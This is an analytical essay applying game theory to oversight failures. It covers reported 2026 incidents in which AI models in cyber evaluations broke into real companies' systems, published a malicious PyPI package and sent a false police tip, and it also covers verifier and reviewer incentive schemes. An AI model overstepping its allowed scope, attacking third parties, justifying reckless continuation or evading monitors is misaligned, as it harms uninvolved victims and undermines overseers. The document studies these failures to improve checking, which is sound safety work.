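Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the models did. In the first incident, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated company, found the real one online and got into a database of its customer or business records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

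OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website that had the same name as an invented target. Meta described a similar break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it had found in a public repository.

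None of these models had to break out of its test environment to reach the internet, because the connection was already open. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, the one with the problematic company name. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the software package had nothing to do with the name. The open connection was common to all three incidents.

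### Who could have checked the seal

The simplest check is to try to reach a public website from the test machine before the exercise starts. This would probably have exposed a connection as open as this one, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that every route to the internet is closed. Only one party needs to run the check, so it is a best-shot task, like Game 1.

| Party | Checks it could have made | When it learned of the fault |
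| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Test the connection; read transcripts and network logs | July 23–24, from its own review |
| Irregular | The same, and compare invented names with real ones | July 27, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | The same as Anthropic | July 29, from Irregular |
| Meta | The same as Anthropic | Late July, from Irregular |
| Google | The same as Anthropic | Late July, from Irregular |
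| Companies the models broke into | Watch their own systems | From July 27, when Anthropic began to notify them |

Anthropic says checks by both Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The other three developers could presumably have made the same checks as Anthropic, although their contracts may have given them less access to Irregular's machines.

Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew before Anthropic's review that the connection was open. OpenAI says it intended the tests to be isolated, and Meta says Irregular was wrong to allow internet access. Irregular calls the access unintentional and says it believed the target company was fictional. It normally compares invented names with existing companies and websites, but it missed this match because the real domain was not widely known.

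The companies under attack could not be relied on to notice it. Anthropic was able to contact two of its models' three victims in July, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security systems, however, did remove the malicious package.

The transcripts, which record each model's actions and written reasoning, contained clear evidence. In all four runs of the first incident, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real. But only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed contained a break-in. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance of seeing one of the six. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Testing the connection doesn't require finding the rare break-ins or telling them apart from the intended attacks.

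### How one discovery led to others

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By July 24, it had identified the three incidents.

One party's discovery thus prompted another to check, which resembles strategic complements, although OpenAI's disclosure contained no information about how carefully anyone was checking Irregular's environments. The disclosure showed that models could get out of tests more easily than developers had assumed, which makes a check more valuable whatever the other monitors are doing. It may also have made the consequences worse for the next company whose models turned out to have attacked someone. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also scanned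 its own evaluations and reported in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. In that set they found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. This is a clearer example of one monitor's work leading another to check more thoroughly, because preparing for METR's review improved Anthropic's own check before METR had reported anything. The chemical-plant experiments in which people expected individual feedback showed a similar effect.

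Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

The search found all four known incidents, which served as a small test of it, much as planted faults would. This is only modest reassurance, because a search that misses 20% of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time. Using Claude to judge Claude's behaviour could also create shared blind spots. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

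The public learned about the incidents later than the developers did. Anthropic published its account on July 30 and OpenAI on August 4, and Meta confirmed its incident the same week. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on August 7 to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before releasing its findings, but Google did not confirm its incidents until September 18.

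Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the staggered announcements made one supplier's problem look like a series of separate breakouts. A monitor who believes that four companies independently lost control of their models will want to examine the models, while one who knows about the shared contractor will examine the contractor's network first.

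### Whether each party relied on another's check

Each developer may have relied on Irregular to make sure the test environments were sealed, while Irregular expected its clients to notice anything strange in the results. As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose that 2% of new test environments have an open connection, and that each open connection costs the developer $1 million. Testing an environment's seal costs the developer $5,000 in staff time and delay.

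If nobody else has tested the seal, the developer's test is worth 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. But if Irregular has already run a test that finds 95% of open connections, only 0.1% of environments still have one, and the developer's test is worth $1,000, so the developer does better to skip it.

This is an equilibrium only if Irregular actually tests the seal. If the developer skips its test because it wrongly believes Irregular has done one, the mistake costs it $15,000 on average. Both parties skipping is therefore not a Nash equilibrium here, just as it wasn't in Game 1. It can still last a long time if neither party sees the other's checks or the faults that get through. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each party does what is best given its beliefs and never observes anything that contradicts them.

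The clients may also have relied on one another. If Irregular fixes a fault for everybody as soon as one client reports it, the first client's test protects all four. In the example, that test is worth $80,000 to the group but only $20,000 to the client that pays for it. A thorough audit of Irregular's network that cost $50,000 would be worthwhile for the four together, but none of them would buy it alone. A developer might also have assumed that a contractor with such demanding clients had already passed somebody's inspection.

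Sharing a contractor makes the clients' tests more likely to fail together, though each client's tests are no less safe on average. If four separate contractors each had an independent 2% chance of leaving a connection open, there would be a 7.8% chance that at least one client had an open connection and almost no chance that all four did. With a single contractor, there is a 2% chance that all four have one. The shared contractor also helped spread the news in July, when Irregular told OpenAI about the fault two days after hearing of it from Anthropic.

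There is little direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way, though one comparison offers slight support. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber evaluation with internet access deliberately switched on. According to OpenAI, the evaluation began on July 25, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In Irregular's environments, which everyone believed were sealed, the January break-in went undiscovered until August. People may well watch less closely when they trust a barrier. But the institute's test also began four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which gave any tester reason to be alert.

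### A misunderstanding about the set-up

The companies describe an ordinary configuration error. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and the first lesson Irregular lists is to communicate more clearly about how each exercise is set up.

The division of work made such a misunderstanding easy. Anthropic supplied the prompt that ruled out internet access, and Irregular built the environment, so a person had to compare the prompt with the environment to notice the mistake. An engineer at Irregular who saw an open connection might not have recognised it as a mistake, because Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests. Someone at Anthropic who read only the prompt would also have seen nothing wrong.

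Time was also short, as Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. On this reading, the parties checked too little because they did not know there was anything to check, not because they decided to save effort and leave the checking to somebody else.

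Critics found Irregular's explanation of the matching name unconvincing. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that the company had offered three incompatible causes: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the chance that a matching domain appears after a test is designed. He also complained that outsiders could not verify anything in the company's post. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that blocking internet access was among "basic control measures".

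The configuration error only partly explains what the models did. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September it withdrew some of that judgement, and it now thinks that its models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the connection would have prevented the damage, but a more cautious model might also have prevented it.

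The misunderstanding is the better explanation of how the connection came to be open, but it does less to explain why it stayed open. Break-ins were rare and hard to spot, but anyone who tested the connection could have found it open, and several organisations with expert staff evidently either did not test it or did not act on the result. They may have trusted one another or never thought of it, and the public statements do not show which.

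### What would show an under-checking equilibrium

Calling this an under-checking equilibrium would require showing that each party served its own interests best by not checking, given what the others did. The companies' internal records could provide much of the evidence.

The contracts would show who had a duty to keep the environment sealed, who would pay for damage, and whether the developers had a right to inspect Irregular's network. If the contracts gave the duty to Irregular alone, the developers were following an agreed division of work, as in the one-sided equilibrium of Game 1, and the failure was in Irregular's check. If the contracts did not assign the duty to anyone, free riding is a more plausible explanation.

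Messages and checklists from before July would show what people expected. If a developer's engineer wrote that Irregular had already tested the connection, that would support the first reading, especially if someone at Irregular wrote the same about the developer. If the question never came up, that would favour the second reading.

It would also help to know how much work a check took. Anthropic found three incidents within two days of starting to look, so a retrospective search was feasible once it had a reason to make one. Testing the connection should take far less work, though even a short delay matters in a 48-hour project. When a test is that easy and the possible loss is large, an under-checking equilibrium is plausible only if the parties thought an open connection was extremely unlikely, or if most of the loss would fall on somebody else. Some of it did fall on the companies that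 the models attacked, which had not agreed to take part and had no say in how carefully anyone checked.

Comparing how often developers tested their own environments with how often they tested Irregular's would be even more informative. If they routinely tested their own but skipped Irregular's, the likely reason would be that they relied on the contractor. Anthropic's wider search found no equally severe incidents outside Irregular's evaluations. This is consistent with Anthropic checking its own environments more carefully, but a single mistake by Irregular would produce the same pattern.

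Collusion, as in Game 3, seems unlikely in Anthropic's case. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing, so it could have kept quiet, but it told them and published an account. OpenAI's earlier disclosure may have made silence riskier, but Anthropic had also begun a search it could have avoided.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic wrote in its July post that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In Game 1, assigning responsibility to one monitor in this way removes the uncertainty about who will check. It works here only if Anthropic also has the access to test a contractor's machines, just as the safety lead in the AI teams needed permission to edit every file.

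Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by August 31, according to Reuters. Outside testers must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run such models without safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block an action while a model is running, reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents.

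Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, and a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that it had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them. It also promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a white paper on safe testing. Its plan to revalidate evaluations before each run mainly involves searching for real domains that match invented names. This search would help with incidents like OpenAI's and Meta's, but it would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Checking before each run that the test environment is sealed would guard against both kinds of incident, and Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented them.

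OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. Written terms on these points address the misunderstanding directly, and could also reduce free riding if they name who must test the connection.

METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). An outside reviewer with this much access can compare what the developer believed with what the contractor's machines were doing, though it may still lack access to Irregular's records.

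More cases came to light on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the break-ins. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The tip came from Anthropic's own testing, so detection can be slow even without a contractor the developer could rely on.

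Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. This lets victims look for damage they would otherwise have missed, but only after a developer has checked its own records and found an incident.

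## Paid verifiers of outsourced AI computation

Anthropic and Irregular had chosen to work together and could have asked each other what they had checked. Some systems for outsourcing AI computation instead pay strangers to check. A provider runs or trains a model on its own machines for a customer, and verifiers then repeat some or all of the computation. Payments usually go through a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers whose operators don't have to trust one another.

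*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind for running models. The provider posts its result with a stake, a deposit that it forfeits if somebody proves the result wrong. The result stands unless a verifier challenges it within a set period. In a challenge, the two sides compare their computations at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. This takes about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion steps. The blockchain then runs that step to settle who is right.

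Finding a false result is therefore a best-shot task, because one verifier can overturn it even if all the others stay silent. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten verifiers has an even chance of being dishonest, at least one is honest 99.9% of the time. But this protects the customer only if honest verifiers actually check, and a check means repeating the whole computation. (A provider could attach a mathematical proof of correctness instead, but Conway and colleagues cite a case where that took about 80 minutes for a model with only 1 million parameters.)

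### The verifier's dilemma

In 2015, Loi Luu and colleagues described the incentive problem, which they called the verifier's dilemma. A verifier earns nothing by checking if no provider cheats, so it does better to stop, but providers gain by cheating if no verifier checks. Early discussion concerned Ethereum, a blockchain whose "miners" competed to add the next block of transactions. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) explains that a miner could get ahead by not verifying transactions that took a long time to check.

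In this game, unlike Games 1 to 3, the provider decides whether there is a fault, which makes it an inspection game. Conway and colleagues analyse a version with one provider and one verifier, using five quantities. The example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | Cost of doing the computation, for either party | 4 |
| R | Verifier's reward for exposing a false result | 30 |
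| L | Verifier's loss if a false result stands | 10 |
| B | Provider's gain if a false result stands | 16 |
| S | Stake that the provider forfeits if exposed | 84 |

The next table gives the verifier's payoff and then the provider's. It leaves out the provider's fee, though S can include a fee that the provider loses if exposed.

| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier checks | R − C = 26, −S = −84 | −C = −4, −C = −4 |
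| Verifier skips | −L = −10, B = 16 | 0, −C = −4 |

No cell is stable. If the provider cheats, the verifier checks. If the verifier checks, the provider prefers to be honest, but then the verifier prefers to skip, and once it skips the provider prefers to cheat. The only equilibrium is a mixed one. Let c be the probability that the provider cheats and v the probability that the verifier checks. The verifier is willing to mix only if checking and skipping give it the same payoff:

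cR − C = −cL, so c = C/(R + L) = 4/40 = 10%.

The provider is willing to mix only if cheating and honesty give it the same payoff:

−vS + (1 − v)B = −C, so v = (B + C)/(B + S) = 20/100 = 20%.

The provider cheats on 10% of jobs and the verifier checks 20% of all jobs, so 8% of results are false and go unchallenged. For the customer, this is an under-checking equilibrium. The verifier would gain nothing on average by checking more often. If the provider cheated on only 9% of jobs, the verifier would have no reason to check at all.

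### Why heavier penalties can reduce auditing

Each party's behaviour in this equilibrium depends on the other's payoffs. Suppose the system raises the provider's stake from 84 to 184. The verifier then needs to check 20/200 = 10% of jobs to keep the provider indifferent. The provider still cheats on 10% of jobs, because the formula for c does not include the stake. The share of jobs with a false result that stands therefore rises from 8% to 9%.

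The larger stake deters cheating at first, but verifiers then find less of it, so they check less until cheating is as attractive as before. Raising the verifier's reward, R, does reduce cheating. If R rises from 30 to 70, the provider cheats on only 5% of jobs, while the verifier still checks 20%. A larger stake can therefore reduce cheating if part of it goes to the verifier that exposes the provider.

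Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call this result the paradox of penalties and trace it to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who wrote about crime and policing. They report that in laboratory inspection games, heavier punishment reduces inspection, as the theory predicts. But offenders also respond to it more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, so penalties are more useful than the formula implies.

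Agarwal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training two AI models together. One, the solver, answers questions and may gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to inspect the answer. In their simplest model, the equilibrium rate of auditing is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by what it loses when an audit exposes it. If the gain is 2 and the loss is 10, the auditor inspects 20% of answers. Raising the loss to 20 lowers the rate to 10%. They claim only that an auditor whose inspections rarely earn a reward learns during training to inspect less, not that a language model reasons about these payoffs.

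Training may never settle at this equilibrium, because two models that keep adapting to each other can cycle through strategies without converging. The researchers therefore changed the rewards during training. A controller repeatedly chose one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently produced good joint results. The researchers scored these results on their own scale, with an uncaught wrong answer as the worst outcome.

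In the experiments, the solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test intended to expose a bug, or declined. Both started from the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table shows the share of all the solver's responses that were wrong programs, on problems held back from training.

| Training | Wrong programs submitted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% |
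| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining problems it would probably have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer those problems, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all problems. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, it submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with simple fixed rewards. It solved fewer of those tasks, though, because it declined many of them. Each result comes from a single training run.

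With the detailed fixed rewards, auditing almost stopped. Midway through that run, the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inspection was no longer worthwhile once correct programs became common, as in the verifier's dilemma. This explanation is doubtful, because about 60% of the solver's responses on the held-out problems were still wrong programs when the run ended, so the auditor still had many errors to find.

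The reward table suggests another cause. The auditor lost nothing by declining when the program was wrong, but it lost 0.15 for a test that missed the bug, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test. A weak auditor could have learned that declining was safer even when there were many bugs to find. The experiments do not test the paradox of penalties directly, because none of the main runs raised only the solver's penalty, but they do show that a plausible set of rewards can train an auditor to stop auditing.

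### Why pass-or-fail reports are not enough

A system designer would prefer a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random) where the provider is always honest and the verifiers always check. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, prove that no such equilibrium exists if verifiers can report only "pass" or "fail".

Suppose such an equilibrium exists. The provider is honest, and honest work always passes, so a verifier that checks will always report "pass". A verifier that reports "pass" without checking receives the same payment for less work. It therefore gains by skipping the check, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

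The argument holds for any number of verifiers and any size of reward, even when payments depend on how the verifiers' reports compare. It does not rule out mixed equilibria like the one above, where cheating is just common enough to make checking worthwhile. It also does not apply when a report must contain something the verifier can learn only by doing the work.

Conway and colleagues use that exception in what they call an attention challenge. The provider first publishes only a fingerprint of its result, which doesn't reveal the result. Each verifier combines the result with its own blockchain address to get a number that looks random, and must respond if the number falls below a threshold. Only someone who knows the result can tell whether a response is due. If a response is due 10% of the time and failing to send one costs more than 40, skipping the check costs more than 4 on average,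 so checking is better even if the provider never cheats.

For a query that costs $0.001 to compute, Conway and colleagues propose a $1 penalty and a 0.1% chance that a verifier must respond. They put the extra cost at $0.002 per query. At exactly these values, the expected penalty for skipping the computation equals the cost of doing it, so the penalty would have to be slightly higher to give verifiers a reason to compute. The scheme also doesn't stop one verifier from doing the computation and sharing the result, which the others could use to work out their own responses.

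### Adding more verifiers

Adding verifiers does not solve the dilemma and can make it worse. Suppose first that faults are honest mistakes, which occur at a rate that does not depend on the verifiers. One result in ten is faulty, a check costs 4 and always finds the fault, and the reward for finding one is 100. A lone verifier earns an average reward of 10 per check, which is more than the cost, so it always checks.

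Suppose several verifiers split the reward equally if they find the same fault. A verifier earns 10 on average if it checks alone, 5 if one other also checks, and 3.3 if two others do. With two verifiers, both check, since 5 is more than the cost of 4. With three or more, they would each lose money if all of them checked. If they cannot agree on who should check, each checks with a probability that makes its expected share of the reward equal to the cost.

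| Verifiers | Chance that a given verifier checks | Chance that nobody checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 48% | 4% |
| 10 | 23% | 7% |
| Very many | Near 0 | Approaches 11% |

In this example, a group checks less reliably than a single verifier when nobody coordinates the work and the reward is large enough for one verifier but too small for all of them to share. The miss rates are lower than in the volunteer's dilemma because the finder gets paid.

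Giving the whole reward to the first finder produces the same table if all the verifiers are equally fast, because each is then equally likely to be first. If one is known to be the fastest, it always checks because it expects to win, and the others stop checking. This works well if checks are perfect, but if they aren't, nobody catches what the fastest verifier misses.

A cheating provider changes the result, because it responds to the verifiers as a group. In the example with a stake of 84, the provider is indifferent between cheating and being honest when the chance that at least one verifier checks is 20%, whether there is one verifier or a hundred. Ten identical verifiers would each check about 2% of the time. Sharing the reward also weakens each verifier's incentive, so checking is worthwhile only if the provider cheats more often. If the verifiers split the reward of 30 and each loses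 10 when a false result stands, cheating rises from 10% of jobs with one verifier to 11.3% with ten. *Flow* (2019), the design document for another blockchain, also concludes that additional verifiers do not help, even when none of them colludes with the provider.

This undermines the 99.9% figure for ten verifiers. The calculation assumes each verifier's honesty is fixed, but a verifier that responds to payoffs checks less as the group grows. Agarwal and colleagues also list free riding among the problems they expect with several auditors, but their experiments used only one.

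### Planted faults

A client can make checking worthwhile even when nobody cheats by paying verifiers for finding planted faults, which are known errors inserted on purpose. Yin and colleagues proposed this remedy for human reviewers.

Suppose a check costs 4, one item in 100 is faulty, and a lone verifier's checks are perfect. If the verifier earns R for each fault it finds and nothing otherwise, it checks when

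0.01R > 4, that is, when R > 400.

Adding 10 planted faults to every 100 ordinary items makes 11 of the 110 faulty, or one in ten. The verifier now checks when 0.1R > 4, which means a reward above 40. If providers then became perfectly honest, 10 of the 110 items would still be faulty, and a reward above 44 would keep the verifier checking.

With or without planting, the client pays slightly more than 4 per item on average. Planting means the client must also pay for checks on the 10 extra items, create them, and keep them out of the finished work. In return, the verifier gets paid about once every 10 items instead of once every 100. The smaller reward also makes fraud less tempting. With a stake of 84, a provider and a verifier could stage a false result and split the profit if the reward were above 400, but they would lose money if it were 44.

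A client can also recheck a random sample of the items that a verifier has passed and fine it for any fault it missed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which a judge reviews some of the answers that the auditor did not flag. They compare it to work by the economist David Rahman, who showed that deliberately induced violations can keep a monitor honest. But with random review, unlike with planted faults, the chance of catching a verifier that skips its checks depends on the real fault rate. If one item in 100 is faulty and the client rechecks a tenth of them, a verifier that skips every check is caught on one item in 1,000, so the fine would have to exceed 4,000.

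### How Proof-of-Learning hides its flags

Zhao and colleagues' system verifies model training. The provider trains in stages, saves the model after each one and publishes a fingerprint of every saved version. A verifier picks some stages, retrains each from the version saved before it, and checks whether the result matches the published fingerprint. The provider must use random numbers that the system specifies, so retraining an honestly trained stage gives the same result.

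Zhao and colleagues reject the simplest way to plant faults, which is to submit entire false training records. Producing a record with only a few false stages takes almost as much work as producing an honest one. If most stages were false, a verifier could recognise the record after checking a single stage and skip the rest.

They therefore have each provider plant harmless deviations, called flags, in its own record. In their experiments, the provider trained 20% of the stages using alternative random numbers, which leaves the training valid but changes the result. The provider committed to a list of these stages in advance, and verifiers saw the list only after submitting their reports.

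Flags come in two types, each with its own random numbers, and a verifier must report which type it found. If there were only one type, a verifier could call every mismatch a flag without investigating, but with two it has to retrain the stage a second time or risk a penalty for guessing wrong. If a provider disguises a faked stage as a flag, honest verifiers contradict the provider's claim about half the time.

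If one run of a stage costs 4, the average check costs 4.8, because flagged stages take two runs. A verifier breaks even when it earns 24 per flag. Zhao and colleagues set the reward higher, at more than 11 times the cost of a run, or 44 in this example. They set the penalty for a wrong report at twice the reward. At a reward of 44, a verifier that checks gains 4 per stage on average. A verifier that reports every stage as normal without checking loses 17.6 per stage on average, because it is wrong about every flagged stage.

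Rewards must also motivate verifiers to check enough stages. Zhao and colleagues calculated what a verifier would gain without flags if it was supposed to check 50 stages and some providers faked a tenth of theirs. Even when such cheating was fairly common, checking 20 to 30 stages was enough to catch most of the cheats. A verifier that checks 20 of a cheating provider's stages finds at least one fake about 88% of the time, and checking 50 raises this only to 99.5%, so the last 30 add little to its earnings. Paying for each flag makes every additional stage worth checking.

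With 1,000 stages, five verifiers and 50 stages to check, checking took each verifier 6.1% as long as training, so all five together added about 30%. The system caught almost all partial fakes. These tests used two small image classifiers and measured how long checking took and the chance of catching a fake. They did not test whether people or firms would choose to save effort, so only the theory supports the claim that verifiers will respond to the rewards.

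### Verifiers who recognise the plants

Planted faults motivate a verifier only if it cannot identify them without checking. Suppose it recognises all 10 plants in the example without checking, perhaps because the client reuses old ones or formats them differently. It collects the reward for each. Checking one of the original 100 items would cost 4 and earn 0.4 on average, so it skips them all and still has a perfect record on planted faults.

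If the verifier recognises only half the planted faults, the remaining 105 items contain 6 faults, and the reward must exceed 70 to make checking them worthwhile. A client can look for this problem by having someone else recheck a sample of ordinary items. A verifier that finds nearly every planted fault but misses many real ones has probably learned to tell the two apart, or else the planted faults are easier to find.

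These systems are designed to make planted tasks and flags impossible to recognise. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for verifying the output of language models, test tasks and live tasks arrive in the same format and through the same interface, so a worker cannot save its effort for the tests. In Zhao and colleagues' system, retraining a stage is the only way to discover a flag, unless the provider reveals where it is.

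A provider that knows where the flags are could help dishonest verifiers, and they could vouch for its faked stages in return. If two of the five verifiers collude with the provider, the chance that checking a faked stage exposes it falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the verifiers would then have to check four times as many stages to deter cheating.

*It Takes Two* (2024), an earlier paper on the verifier's dilemma, concludes that flags work well against lazy verifiers as long as the expected reward covers the cost of checking. Verifiers that deliberately misreport are harder to deal with because somebody also has to verify their reports. If no trusted party can do that, the system may have to base payments on how the verifiers' reports compare.

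## Reviewers paid for agreeing with one another

A company that hires people or language models to review AI outputs can face the same difficulty as a blockchain with no trusted party. When a reviewer says whether an answer is accurate or an image is acceptable, the company can't check the verdict without judging the item itself. It can instead give each item to two reviewers and pay them when their verdicts match. This is the simplest form of peer prediction, which pays reviewers based on how their reports compare with each other when the truth is not available. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005.

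Agreement between reviewers is a reasonable sign of care, because two people who study the same item closely tend to see the same thing, but two reviewers also agree if they both approve everything.

### Why blind approval pays

Suppose 90% of items are sound, a check costs 0.05 and always gives the right verdict, and each of two reviewers earns 1 whenever their verdicts match. If both check, their verdicts always match. If both approve everything without looking, their verdicts still always match, and they save the cost of checking. If one checks and the other approves everything, their verdicts match only on the 90% of items that are sound.

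| | B checks | B approves blindly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checks | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.90 |
| A approves blindly | 0.90, 0.85 | 1, 1 |

Both reviewers checking is an equilibrium, and so is both approving blindly. As in Game 3, the reviewers prefer the equilibrium in which neither checks, while the client prefers the one in which both do. If only one reviewer checks and the other approves everything, the one who checks goes unpaid on exactly the items where it finds a fault.

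If p is the chance that B checks, A expects 0.85 + 0.10p from checking and 1 − 0.10p from approving blindly, so A does better by checking only when p > 0.75. Paying more for a match lowers this threshold towards 0.5 but never below it, because a higher reward also makes matching a blind approver more attractive.

### Subtracting agreement that takes no work

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a rule for yes-or-no verdicts under which blind approval earns nothing. Reviewers A and B each get 1 if their verdicts on a shared item match. The client then picks another item that only A reviewed and one that only B reviewed, and subtracts 1 from each reviewer's score if those two verdicts match. Verdicts on unrelated items can match only because of the reviewers' general habits, so the subtraction cancels the agreement those habits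 produce.

In the example, two careful reviewers always agree on the shared item. The two unrelated items are both sound 81% of the time and both faulty 1% of the time, so the verdicts on them match 82% of the time. Each reviewer therefore earns an average of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 per item. Two blind approvers match on everything and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Reviewers who toss coins that say "approve" 90% of the time also earn 0, because they match on 82% of shared items and 82% of unrelated ones. (The simplified formula in the paper's Proposition 3 gives 0.09 for careful reviewers, because it drops a factor of 2.)

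After subtracting the cost of checking, the payoffs are:

| | B checks | B approves blindly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checks | 0.13, 0.13 | −0.05, 0 |
| A approves blindly | 0, −0.05 | 0, 0 |

Blind approval is still an equilibrium. If B approves everything and A checks, A's verdicts match B's on 90% of both shared and unrelated items, so A earns nothing by checking and loses 0.05. But both reviewers now do better when both check, so the rule has turned a collusion problem, as in Game 3, into a coordination problem, as in Game 2. The tipping point falls from 0.75 to 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28.

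Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reviewing is an equilibrium under their rule and that no other equilibrium pays a reviewer more. They assume that reviewers don't know who else has their items, so they cannot collude, and that reviewers can't tell items apart before starting work on them. Reviewers would earn just as much in an equilibrium where everybody checks carefully and then reports the opposite of what they found, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky.

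The reward shrinks when checks are less accurate or faults are rarer. If each check is right 90% of the time, careful reviewers earn 0.115 instead of 0.18. If 99% of items are sound and checks are perfect, they earn only about 0.02, and the client has to multiply the reward by at least 2.5 to cover the cost of 0.05. Planting faults could help, as it could with human reviewers of very reliable AI.

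Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that blind approval stops being an equilibrium if there is any chance that a reviewer's partner is a trusted person who always checks. But the smaller that chance is, the larger the reward must be. If everyone else approves blindly and A's partner is trusted 1% of the time, checking earns A an average of 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018, so the client would have to multiply the reward by about 28 to make checking worthwhile. At that reward, once everybody checked, each reviewer would earn about 5 per item, a hundred times the cost of the check.

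### Agreement on a cheaper cue

Whether honest checking pays best depends on what else reviewers can see. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that earlier work assumed each reviewer had only one piece of information about an item. A real reviewer can also see features that take almost no effort to notice and may be unrelated to quality, such as an essay's length, formatting or grammatical mistakes.

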